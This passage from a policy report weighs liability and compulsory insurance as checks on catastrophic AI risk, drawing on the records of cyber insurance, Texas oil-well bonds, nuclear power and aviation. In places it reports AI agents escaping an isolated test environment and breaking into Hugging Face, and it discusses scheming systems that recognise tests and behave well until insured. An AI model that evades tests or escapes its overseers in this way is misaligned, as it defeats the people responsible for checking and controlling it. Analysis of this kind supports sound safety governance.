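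Watching rivals is less attractive than sharing a tool with them. Halving one rival's risk would save each of the other four developers $50 million a year, so each might wait for another to do the work. They also can't easily inspect one another's laboratories, and a competitor outside the government's reach wouldn't pay or agree to audits. The savings are also small compared with the potential gains. In Weil's earlier example, a single system brought an expected gain of $50 billion, and a developer expecting that much might accept a few hundred million dollars a year in shared liability.

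Each developer would have the same incentive as before to make its own system safe. It loses everything in the $500 billion disaster under either rule, so a precaution that halved only its own risk would still save it $50 million a year. This holds if the others start paying only after the responsible developer has run out of money. Friedman prefers that rule because it limits moral hazard, but he worries that it could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough or let a less scrupulous buyer take over its staff and technology. If the others instead started paying once the company had paid a smaller amount, such as $20 billion, the company would survive but have less to lose. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the company must repay.

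Friedman also points out that moral hazard exists already, because the public bears whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay. Moving that cost to the developer's rivals would at least give it to people who understand the technology and could press the developer to be more careful. But each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These all measure a company's size rather than its care, so a developer that doubled its safety budget without shrinking would owe just as much for its rivals' disasters.

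Like insurance, Friedman's plan needs strong liability law behind it. Nobody could enforce that law after human extinction, so the developers would have no reason to watch one another for that danger. They might still help prevent it by sharing a tool that made AI systems honest, but they would have a financial reason to share the tool only if it also prevented disasters after which someone could still sue them.

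## Insurers as a check on overconfident developers

Peter McCluskey's main argument for an insurance requirement works without anyone putting a price on extinction. He worries most about a developer that wrongly thinks its system is safe but is rational enough to respond to penalties for medium-sized accidents. In his example, a careless laboratory wants to train a system that McCluskey thinks has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The laboratory's insurer only has to think that the system has a 5% chance of starting a minor war, even if it disagrees with him about extinction.

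Suppose the war would do $50 billion of damage. The developer puts the chance of war at 0.1%, the insurer puts it at 5%, and a $500 million precaution would halve it. A strictly liable developer that could pay the whole $50 billion would still skip the precaution, because it would expect to save only $25 million. But the insurer expects to lose $2.5 billion, so it charges at least that much, or at least $1.25 billion if the developer takes the precaution. The developer then takes the precaution to get the cheaper policy, even if it thinks the insurer's estimate is far too high. If the precaution also halves the risk of extinction, that risk falls from 5% to 2.5% on McCluskey's estimate.

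Liability alone could not have done this, even though the developer had enough money to pay damages. Weil's plan has a similar purpose. A developer would need an insurer's approval before releasing a system, so a more cautious decision-maker could block one that the developer wrongly thought was safe.

If the developer was right about the 0.1%, however, it has spent $500 million to avert $25 million of expected damage from war. The argument therefore depends on the insurer judging the danger better than the developer does, charging less for safer behaviour, and being free to refuse cover. The precautions it demands must also work against extinction as well as war. Near-miss damages depend on the same assumption. An insurer might be satisfied if the developer cut its system off from military networks, but that would do little to stop a system that could take control some other way.

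### Does the insurer know better?

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust developers' own risk estimates. The first is that young organisations tend to neglect rare disasters, and the optimistic culture of startups makes this worse. The second is a winner's curse, in which the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 5%, and five developers estimate it at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Their average estimate is correct, but if each would release a system only when it thought the risk was below 2%, the only one to release it would be the developer that most underestimated the risk.

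OpenAI's breaches this summer support the view that developers misjudge their own safeguards, since its agents escaped from a test environment the company thought it had isolated. The evidence about Anthropic is less clear. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. An overconfident company would be unlikely to volunteer that, although a company selling shares has legal reasons to mention everything that could go wrong.

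The winner's curse affects insurers too. If five insurers made the same five estimates and competed on price, the developer would buy from the one that estimated 1%, and pay a fifth of what the policy should cost. Trout's list of the failures that critics have documented includes underpricing to win market share. This is a good reason to prefer, as he does, a single specialised insurer, ideally one owned jointly by the developers. If that insurer averaged its owners' estimates, it would arrive at 5%. Averaging wouldn't help if all five developers were too optimistic for the same reason, such as faith in a safety method that doesn't work.

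Insurers also know much less about the technology than developers do. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from a Washington think tank, cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not evaluate the leading models because developers restrict access to some of them and the public tests have become too easy to tell the models apart. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and described most of the answers as "informed by views and opinions rather than data". Anthropic warned investors that insurers' expertise and capacity might not be enough to cover a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

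Some insurers may be overconfident too. Trout and colleagues compare two surveys. In one, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These customers mostly use AI rather than build it, but insurers that misjudge the risk from an ordinary company's use of AI seem unlikely to judge a frontier laboratory more accurately.

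An insurer could still judge the risk better than a developer if it had stronger reasons to use its information carefully. Trout points out that the law makes insurers hold capital against rare losses, and that they aren't racing to build the most capable model. He also finds that insurers price catastrophes fairly well when they knowingly cover them, with American nuclear power as his main example. An insurer that understands how little it knows will charge extra or refuse cover, but one that hasn't noticed it is covering AI will charge nothing for that risk.

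### How insurers influence safety

Some insurers have started testing AI systems so they can charge less for safer ones. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base specialist AI policies on simulations of how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit of the technology. Insurers can also repeat the tests after selling the policy.

Insurers see many companies' accidents, so they can learn things that no single company would. Trout and colleagues give the example of the Closed Claims Project, which pooled records of medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors. This helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to get. They want AI insurers to build a similar shared database of incidents. Insurers usually prefer to keep such records from competitors, but Trout and colleagues expect AI data to lose its value quickly, which would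 weaken the reason to hoard it but also make the database less useful.

Insurers can also reduce claims through research. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and car insurers later paid for crash tests. Trout explains their motive with the example of a fire. Someone who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire that doesn't spread.

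The same reasoning applies to AI safety research. In the earlier example of Friedman's plan, a tool that halved the risk at all five developers saved its inventor $50 million a year under ordinary liability. An insurer that covered the same losses for all five would save $250 million, so it would have a much stronger reason to pay for the tool. An insurer that covered only one of the five would save $50 million, the same as the inventor.

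Exclusions, the clauses that list what a policy won't pay for, can encourage customers to take precautions, but broad ones may not. An insurer might refuse to pay for accidents at companies that let AI agents spend money without human approval, which would give customers a reason to require approval. But CSIS reports that the insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed a clause excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. No precaution would restore the cover, so the clause gives customers no reason to take one, though it may persuade some to avoid AI altogether.

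### When moral hazard does most damage

Trout's 2025 paper treats moral hazard as one of several forces. He argues that an insurer can improve a company's incentives more if they were badly distorted before it bought insurance, for example by overconfidence, competition or a lack of money to pay damages. He also considers whether the insurer is likely to make the effort to improve them, which depends on the customer, the risk and the competition between insurers.

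In the minor war example, the overconfident developer would pay at most $25 million to halve the risk if it had no insurance. With full cover at a flat premium, it would pay nothing, so the public would lose at most $25 million worth of care to moral hazard. If the premium instead followed the insurer's estimate of the risk, the developer could be led to pay up to $1.25 billion for the same precaution.

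Suppose a careful developer agrees with the insurer that the chance of war is 5%, and can pay the full $50 billion. Without insurance, it would pay up to $1.25 billion to halve the risk. With full cover at a flat premium, its only financial reason to pay for that reduction would be to protect its reputation and anything else the policy didn't cover. A badly priced insurance requirement would therefore weaken the incentives of careful developers more than those of reckless ones.

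Trout argues that even crude prices would slow the industry, because premiums would still rise with a company's size and the scale on which it used AI. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $2 a year for each user. Expanding from 100 million to 200 million users would cost another $200 million a year, so the developer might expand more slowly. But extra testing would not lower its premium. A slower release gives researchers more time, which helps somewhat to reduce the risk of extinction, but a charge per user would have no effect on a system that escaped during testing, before it had any users.

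### What happened with cyber insurance

The best-documented case against relying on insurers comes from insurance against hacking and data theft. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces this insurance to a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits.

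In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to make this market grow. Officials and companies hoped that insurers would improve computer security as they had improved fire safety, where people install sprinklers to get cover. Insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and offer discounts for them. They could also update their requirements every year, while a government might take many years to pass one rule.

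The market grew, but most premiums had little to do with how well a company protected itself. Insurers also failed to foresee a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums when claims jumped in 2019 and 2020.

Insurers often couldn't learn which safeguards worked against these attacks, because they didn't know which ones the victims had in place. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes kept that information out of the record, since a written finding that the victim had been careless could help someone sue it. Leaving it out reduced what the insurer had to pay for one attack but made the next one harder to prevent. CSIS also reports critics' charge that insurers may have helped finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

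Waiting for insurers also delayed legislation. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, twenty years after California's law and ten years after the meeting in Washington. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same delay with AI unless governments act early. They want mandatory reports, audits and tests instead of heavier liability, but they admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require.

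Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed on basic requirements such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making it standard. CSIS sides with the critics, saying that cyber insurers never acquired tools for seeing how well their customers protected themselves. Both accounts could be partly right, since an outside scan can find an unpatched server but can't show whether employees are careless.

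Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers price the risk well enough in aggregate, but doesn't show that they made anyone safer. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $60 million in claims has the same profit margin whether attacks on its customers are falling or attacks are rising and it has raised premiums to keep up.

Trout's better argument is that AI differs from cybersecurity in ways that should help insurers. An insurer can stress-test an AI system cheaply by trying to make it misbehave, and AI accidents are less likely to involve an opponent who adapts to every new defence. But he makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators. A system that could recognise a test might behave well until the insurer had issued the policy. The tests would then be better at detecting ordinary errors than at detecting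 the kind of system that people fear could cause extinction.

He agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that an insurer sometimes gains more by spending on lawyers than on safety. He proposes making developers report incidents and holding them strictly liable for catastrophes, so that they gain nothing by hiding evidence of carelessness. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, he says, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and medicine also improved over those years, so the whole decline can't be credited to insurers.

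The two sides are partly describing different markets. Cyber insurers sell to thousands of ordinary companies, and a thorough inspection often costs more than it saves. An insurer wouldn't spend $200,000 inspecting a company that pays a $50,000 premium. Trout's proposed insurer would have a handful of customers and cover only catastrophes. If it charged one laboratory $2.5 billion, it could spend $20 million inspecting that laboratory without much affecting its profit. This makes his plan more promising than the record of cyber insurance suggests. But when cyber insurers faced possible catastrophes, many excluded state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure.

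Several people in this debate would gain from a larger AI insurance market. Trout says he finished his research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and received no money from it. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the work. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* discloses that he had earlier consulted for the company. His co-authors on that paper, Dattani and Kvist, founded the company. Both also sit on the boards of AI safety organisations, and Kvist used to work for Anthropic. The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues had authors from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Schwarcz is a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Wolff is a professor at Tufts University.

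### Could an insurer say no?

An insurer can stop a dangerous release only if the developer cannot bypass the insurer. The easiest way to do that is to self-insure. Many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that exists to insure its parent, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored the idea.

A captive insurer with $50 billion would solve the judgment-proof problem, because victims could collect, but it would do nothing about overconfidence. The parent company would choose the people who estimated the risk, and if it put the chance of war at 0.1%, they probably would too. McCluskey would let developers prove that they can pay instead of buying a policy, although he recognises that self-insurance might make the requirement ineffective. His argument about overconfidence is a reason to drop that alternative. Trout would ban captives that insure only their parent. He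 also points out that they give giants such as Google and Microsoft, which already have them, an advantage over smaller competitors.

McCluskey expects some countries to allow insurers that sell cheap certificates but could never pay a large claim. A developer could also avoid stricter insurers by moving its training to one of these countries, unless governments agreed on which insurers to accept.

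The jointly owned insurer that Trout prefers would be harder for developers to avoid, and no single developer could control its board. But it might also have more difficulty refusing coverage. American competition law exempts insurers from many of its rules but not from the rule against boycotts, so Trout says the insurer could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. It would need good evidence that a system was too dangerous, or the developer could accuse its rivals of using safety as an excuse to shut it out.

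If the developers don't set up such an insurer, Trout suggests that the government might require cover and more or less force insurance companies to provide it through a shared pool. That would guarantee the supply of insurance, but if the pool had to accept every developer, it could respond to risk only by raising the premium. A developer that expected to earn $50 billion from a system might pay a $2.5 billion premium without changing anything, in which case the pool would not serve as Weil's cautious decision-maker.

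Governments might not tolerate a refusal anyway. Insurers cut back terrorism cover or stopped selling it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. Large construction projects stalled because banks often wouldn't lend without that cover, so the government provided subsidised support. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare something similar for AI, partly because it fears that a lack of insurance will slow American companies down. Politicians who share that fear are unlikely to let an insurer block the country's leading laboratory.

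### The market in late 2026

Insurers have spent much of 2026 getting permission to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three versions, the broadest of which removes coverage for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability policy. The others exclude only some of these. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 such exclusions filed by insurers across 49 states by the middle of the year. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April, according to reporting cited by CSIS.

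Insurers may not use the AI exclusions they file. AIG has permission to apply one but told regulators it had no plans to, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. But in July a lawyer who specialises in insurance disputes saw "a major shift" in how insurers treat AI, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that more insurers were asking about the clauses.

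Most cover for AI accidents is currently what the industry calls "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The insurer may therefore have to pay for a risk it never priced. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way. A customer with silent cover pays the same premium however much it tests its systems, so these policies create moral hazard without giving the insurer any influence over the customer's precautions.

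A few specialists sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer, while the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Munich Re each offer up to $50 million. The low end of McCluskey's range is 200 times that larger limit. Many of the customers are businesses that use AI rather than the laboratories he worries about, but the largest developers also buy some of these policies, partly to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk.

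Even a specialist policy may not cover a system that behaves unexpectedly. Bloomberg Law found that some policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. That exclusion could rule out most frontier models, since Anthropic says developers cannot fully control what their models do.

It is hard to find evidence that the summer's break-ins made insurers price AI more carefully. The Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting new exclusions for AI agents. CSIS treats these as a sign of the market's reaction, but OpenAI didn't admit that its models had broken into Hugging Face until eleven days later, so the break-in can't have prompted them. The office was still considering them in the autumn. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, then wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would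 be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer did so.

Insurers may be putting some pressure on the people who run AI companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying more for the insurance that protects its directors and executives from personal lawsuits. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny this cover after a company reports a safety problem internally. He intended this to help enforce the industry's voluntary agreement on safety controls. The threat of losing cover might also lead executives to stop people from putting safety problems in writing, as happened with cyber insurance.

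Hardly any insurer seems to be deliberately pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe. CSIS says none has credibly priced the risk of a single faulty model causing losses at thousands of companies at once. Insurers have most reason to worry about this kind of catastrophe, because more than 80% of business deployments depend on three model providers. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if the industry works together. In the meantime, they advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as losses from a failure at one of the big model providers.

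McCluskey's argument therefore relies on an insurer that doesn't yet exist. Today's policies almost certainly exclude the minor war in his example. If an insurance requirement let insurers keep that exclusion, they would have no reason to ask whether a system might start a war.

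## What compulsory insurance did to safety in other dangerous industries

No government has yet made AI developers carry insurance against catastrophes, but governments have imposed similar rules on other industries. Since 2002, Texas has required every oil and gas producer to guarantee its clean-up costs, and American nuclear plants have had to carry insurance for decades. Makers of small aircraft, cars and vaccines faced a steep rise in liability during the 1970s and 1980s, and economists have studied whether their products became safer.

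### Oil and gas wells in Texas

A well that has stopped producing can pollute groundwater until somebody plugs it. A small producer could avoid the expense of plugging by going bankrupt, which left the state with an "orphan" well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to put up financial security. A producer could deposit cash or buy a bond, under which another company promises to pay if the producer doesn't plug its wells. A producer with one to ten wells could comply with a $25,000 bond, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that companies selling the bonds considered a producer's finances and safety record when they set the premium.

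*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses Texas's staggered introduction of the rule as an experiment. Each producer had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. Producers couldn't choose their renewal month, so those who had to comply in April were much like those who had until December. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of bonded and unbonded producers in the same month, when both faced the same oil price.

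The smallest four-fifths of producers cut their output by about 5% once they were bonded. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, 28% of the smallest fifth left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure went from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smallest producers had revenue of less than $27,000 a year, hardly more than the bond itself.

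Their best wells mostly kept producing under new owners. The smallest 60% of producers transferred 12.8% of their high-quality leases that year, about three times the usual rate.

| What Boomhower measured | Change | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells left each month by departing producers | From about 16 to about 3 | The data omit orphan wells that the state had since plugged |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down by 22% to 24% | The fall dates from the passing of the law, before anyone needed a bond |
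| Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas), per active drilling rig | Down by 69% | Half the records don't reliably identify the producer |

The missing orphan wells would bias the result only if Texas had been more willing to plug wells abandoned just before the rule than wells abandoned just after it, and Boomhower sees no reason to suspect that. The early fall in violations could be an effect of the rule, since a producer that expected to need a bond soon had a reason to improve its record before applying for one. Large producers, which could already pay for their damage, showed no meaningful change in violations.

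The evidence on blowouts is weaker. Boomhower could count blowouts only for the whole state, so he can't show that small producers were responsible for the fall. Using Louisiana, which had not changed its rules, as a comparison reduced the estimated fall to 51%, with a margin of error so wide that the true figure could be close to zero or close to 100%. Texas also changed several other rules in 2001 and 2002, but most were procedural, such as allowing producers to apply for drilling permits electronically.

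Boomhower puts the damage from an average orphan well at about $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, so 13 fewer orphan wells a month would avoid almost $19 million in damage a year. He warns that the estimate rests on many strong assumptions, but the study is the best evidence that compulsory insurance can make an industry safer.

### How a fixed requirement lost its value

The improvement in Texas was large for such a small bond. Boomhower estimated that plugging a well and cleaning up the site cost the state about $14,300. A producer with one well would therefore lose more by giving up a $25,000 bond than by plugging the well, but a producer with ten wells would save money by abandoning them, unless the bond's seller had anticipated this and charged accordingly or refused to sell.

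But Texas had last revised the size of the bond in 1991, while the cost of plugging wells kept rising. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the average cost rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026. A $25,000 bond would now be less than the average cost of plugging one well, so it would no longer give even the owner of a single well enough reason to plug it.

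In March 2026, Texas had a record 3,632 orphan wells approved for plugging at public expense, at an estimated cost of $202 million. The Pulitzer Center (2021) found that producers' bonds covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. These figures don't contradict Boomhower, who measured what happened in the first few years, but they suggest that a requirement stated as a fixed sum can stop working while still in force.

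The damage AI could do might outgrow such a requirement much faster. Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of cover when its worst insurable accident would do $100 billion of damage, and the possible damage doubles every year. The cover would fall from 10% of the possible damage to 0.6% in four years. Weil's proposal would raise the required cover as systems gain dangerous capabilities, but somebody would have to keep measuring those capabilities.

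Large oil companies also avoid the expense by transferring low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). An AI developer might similarly hand a risky project to a poorly funded partner, so an insurance requirement would have to apply to the AI system rather than to the company that first built it.

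Regulators may then be afraid to enforce the rule. *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that regulators are lenient with a company that can't afford its clean-up costs, because strict enforcement could bankrupt it and leave taxpayers with the bill. One of its examples, Diversified Energy, owned roughly 68,000 wells and had a market value of $1.14 billion, or about $17,000 per well. A government that wanted an AI developer to survive long enough to compensate its victims, or to keep up with China, would have a similar reason to be lenient.

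### Nuclear power

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely than oil does, because the accidents that matter most are rare and can cause more damage than a company is worth. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, American plant operators must carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than the operator's policy covers, all the operators contribute to the rest, much as AI developers would under Friedman's plan. The law also caps the industry's total liability.

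Trout's 2024 paper on the subject describes three features of liability that he wants to copy for AI. Liability is strict. It is exclusive, so a single party is liable for an accident and victims don't have to sue a long chain of suppliers. It is also capped, so insurers know the most they could lose.

According to Trout, a pool called American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on insuring nuclear plants against liability for harm to outsiders. Serious accidents are too rare to provide useful claims records, so the pool's engineers study how an accident could unfold and inspect the plants regularly. They share their reports and recommendations with the operators.

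The utilities also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and spreads good practice. It normally keeps its findings private, but when one utility ignored its warnings, the institute reported them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A cyber insurer's questionnaire probably could not bring about such a change.

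However, nobody can say how much safer the insurers made the plants, because insurance, federal regulation and the industry's own inspections operated together, and there are no similar American plants without compulsory cover to compare them with. Trout himself attributes part of the institute's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of tougher regulation.

Because accidents are rare, the insurers' effect is even harder to measure. Suppose 100 reactors each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster every year. The chance of getting through 50 years without one is 61%. If inspections halved the yearly risk, that chance would be 78%. A clean record would be likely either way, so it would be weak evidence of whether the inspections worked.

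### What the nuclear comparison claims for AI

Trout argues that the conditions that made nuclear insurers useful would also exist for catastrophic AI risks. Insurers usually hesitate to pay for safety research because their competitors can use the results, and they hesitate to give customers unwelcome advice because the customers can leave. If AI catastrophes are so large that insurers have to pool their money to cover them, there will be little competition. And if the insurance is compulsory, a developer that dislikes its insurer's advice can't choose to operate uninsured.

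This is a plausible account of how such an insurer would behave once it existed. The nuclear case is weaker evidence that one will appear for AI, since most insurers in 2026 are looking for ways to exclude the risk. Nuclear insurers also inspect machines that change little over decades, while an AI insurer would have to start its inspections again every few months.

Trout would make the developer alone liable for a catastrophe, even if another company was using the system at the time. He expects users to have less control as systems become more autonomous, so the developer can usually prevent an accident at the lowest cost. But exclusive liability would give the business using the system less reason to supervise it properly. That matters less if a system escapes its developer's laboratory than if a careless customer connects it to a power grid.

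Trout argues that the cap on liability need not encourage risk-taking, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If the law sets the cap well above what a developer owns and requires it to insure up to that amount, the developer has more at stake than it would without the requirement. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and thinks it would only make them scale back their activity.

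Some supporters of liability would welcome less AI development. A developer that has run out of useful precautions can still lower the risk by training fewer powerful systems or waiting longer between them. Trout wants to keep premiums affordable because he thinks advanced AI could bring large benefits to people who never pay for it. Someone who assigns a high probability to extinction would weigh those benefits differently.

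Trout's paper is about catastrophes that are still insurable. He leaves larger ones to his separate plan for the state to act as insurer, and he doesn't claim that the nuclear model solves the problem of extinction.

Developers might want nuclear-style inspections to protect their reputations. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt every nuclear operator, and the industry set up its institute that year. Trout expects an AI disaster on that scale to damage all the leading developers as well. But each developer would bear only part of the loss, so it might leave prevention to the others unless somebody required it to take part.

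### Aircraft, cars and vaccines

McCluskey cites small aircraft as a warning that liability can stifle an industry. The annual cost of defending and paying claims against American makers of these aircraft rose from $24 million to $210 million between 1976 and 1986. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by Polinsky and Shavell, reviews two studies that examined whether the planes became safer as a result.

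Two studies found no sign that liability made aircraft safer. One, by Robert Martin, compared 1950 to 1969, before aircraft makers faced strict liability, with 1970 to 1989. Fatal accident rates fell in both periods, but more slowly in the second. This doesn't prove that liability was useless, because the easiest improvements may have come first. Liability costs were also small, at about $223,600 per fatality in 1985. Even adjusted for inflation, that is less than a tenth of the $10 million at which regulators value a life, although many crashes are not the manufacturer's fault.

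Liability may even have made flying more dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 2008 study by Nelson and Drews, which found that strict liability reduced sales of new planes, so people kept flying older, less safe ones. Liability could cause a similar problem in AI if it discouraged a developer from replacing a flawed system with a better one. But unlike new planes, which are usually safer than the ones they replace, new AI systems could be more dangerous because they are usually more capable, so delaying them might save lives.

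Congress reduced liability with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. Martin's data end before the Act, so they can't show whether it revived production or led to more accidents. Cirrus Design's later success suggests that buyers can reward safety themselves. It became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes, in significant part because its planes had a parachute that could lower the whole aircraft to the ground.

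The findings for cars and vaccines are similar. John Graham looked for an effect of liability on American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found essentially none. He also examined five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a crash. He concluded that manufacturers would eventually have made all five improvements without lawsuits, mainly because of pressure from regulators and concern for their own reputations. Ford changed the tanks of older Pintos voluntarily, even though this could have looked like an admission of guilt in court. But Graham also found that liability alone could have brought about some of the improvements, or could have hastened them.

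Lawsuits over the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. If manufacturers had no better vaccine ready, the lawsuits couldn't have made them switch to one quickly.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that liability adds little to the safety of widely sold products, because customers and regulators already punish manufacturers for dangerous ones. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, since legal costs average more than a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

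The evidence from planes, cars and vaccines is limited. Regulation and other things that affect accidents were changing at the same time as liability. Customers and regulators may also watch these products more closely than most, so liability could do more to make other products safer.

### Customers, strangers and the size of the company

The evidence from Texas and aviation conflicts less than it first appears to, because someone who buys a plane can choose a safer one, while a family whose well water an oil company pollutes was never its customer. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability is easier to justify for harm to strangers than for harm to customers. Most people killed in an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer, so the disappointing results for aircraft and cars are a poor guide to what liability would do for AI.

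The Texas results are encouraging, but they came almost entirely from small companies that couldn't pay for their damage. Compulsory cover made no measurable difference to how often large oil producers broke the rules, and the leading AI developers resemble those producers for any accident they could afford. Even Anthropic resembles a small producer when the accident is a $500 billion catastrophe. But the low end of McCluskey's range, $10 billion, is less than a tenth of Anthropic's cash on hand, whereas a Texas bond cost the smallest producers nearly a year's revenue if they had to put up the whole sum themselves.

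A requirement of that size would be much harder for small AI companies to meet than for large ones. Some might sell their best technology to a larger developer, as small oil producers sold their best wells to larger companies. That would make the industry safer if the large developers were more careful, as the large producers were in Texas, but McCluskey's overconfident laboratory could just as easily be a large one.

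### Frequent accidents and known remedies

Texas could also estimate the danger from an orphan well by counting past cases of pollution. Orphan wells polluted groundwater in 24 confirmed cases between 1993 and 2002, when there were about 1,159 such wells on average, so the risk was roughly 0.2% per well each year. Boomhower treats this as a minimum, because some pollution goes unnoticed. Nobody can use this method to estimate, even roughly, the risk of an AI system killing a million people.

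Part of the Texas result may not have required those figures. A bond seller could reject a nearly bankrupt producer with a long list of violations without knowing the exact risk from each well. An AI insurer could likewise turn away the worst applicants based on their finances, past incidents and safety staff. Setting a premium that rewards one more month of testing is much harder, and would require the kind of accident data that AI lacks.

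Producers also had a clear task: plug the well with cement. An inspector could see whether they had done it, and the state could call in the bond if they abandoned the well unplugged, even if no water had been polluted yet. AI developers have comparable remedies for some dangers, such as properly isolating a test environment. Nobody yet has a remedy as dependable for a system that hides its aims, so an insurer can't require one, but it could still insist that the developer wait.

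The harm in Texas was limited too. An orphan well does about $120,000 of damage on average, so a $25,000 bond covered about a fifth of it for a producer with one well. That was enough to change behaviour because plugging the well cost less than losing the bond. Insurance that covers a small part of the possible harm can therefore work well if the precaution is cheap and the insured loss is the one people want to prevent. AI insurance would not meet the second condition for extinction, which the policy would not cover.

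The Texas data contain one hint that cover for one kind of harm can reduce another. The bonds guaranteed that producers would plug their wells, but blowouts seem to have become rarer as well. Perhaps producers who abandoned wells were careless in general, and the requirement drove them out of business. If AI developers who are careless about small accidents are also careless about extinction, an insurer could reduce both dangers by refusing to cover those developers, even if no single precaution worked against both. But the blowout figures are the least certain of Boomhower's results, and the careless producers in Texas were too poor to stay in business without a bond. A careless AI developer might be rich enough to buy whatever cover the law required.

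## How likely an insurance requirement is to improve safety

Texas could enforce its bond rule because every oil producer needed a state licence and nobody can move a well abroad. AI developers don't need a licence like this, and they can train a system in another country. Peter McCluskey considered this kind of evasion in 2023 when he guessed how an insurance requirement for AI would turn out.

### Five scenarios

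McCluskey wanted the world's most ambitious laboratories to carry insurance for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He described five possible results and gave each a probability, assuming that countries had already agreed to impose strict liability for accidents resembling foom. He said the numbers only indicated his vague intuitions.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
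| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to write policies, courts keep raising damages, and work on the most advanced AI stops |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Laboratories postpone risky training runs, while startups build powerful systems that fall outside the rule |
| Hoped-for outcome | 10% | Development slows by a year or two, and developers do more safety research |
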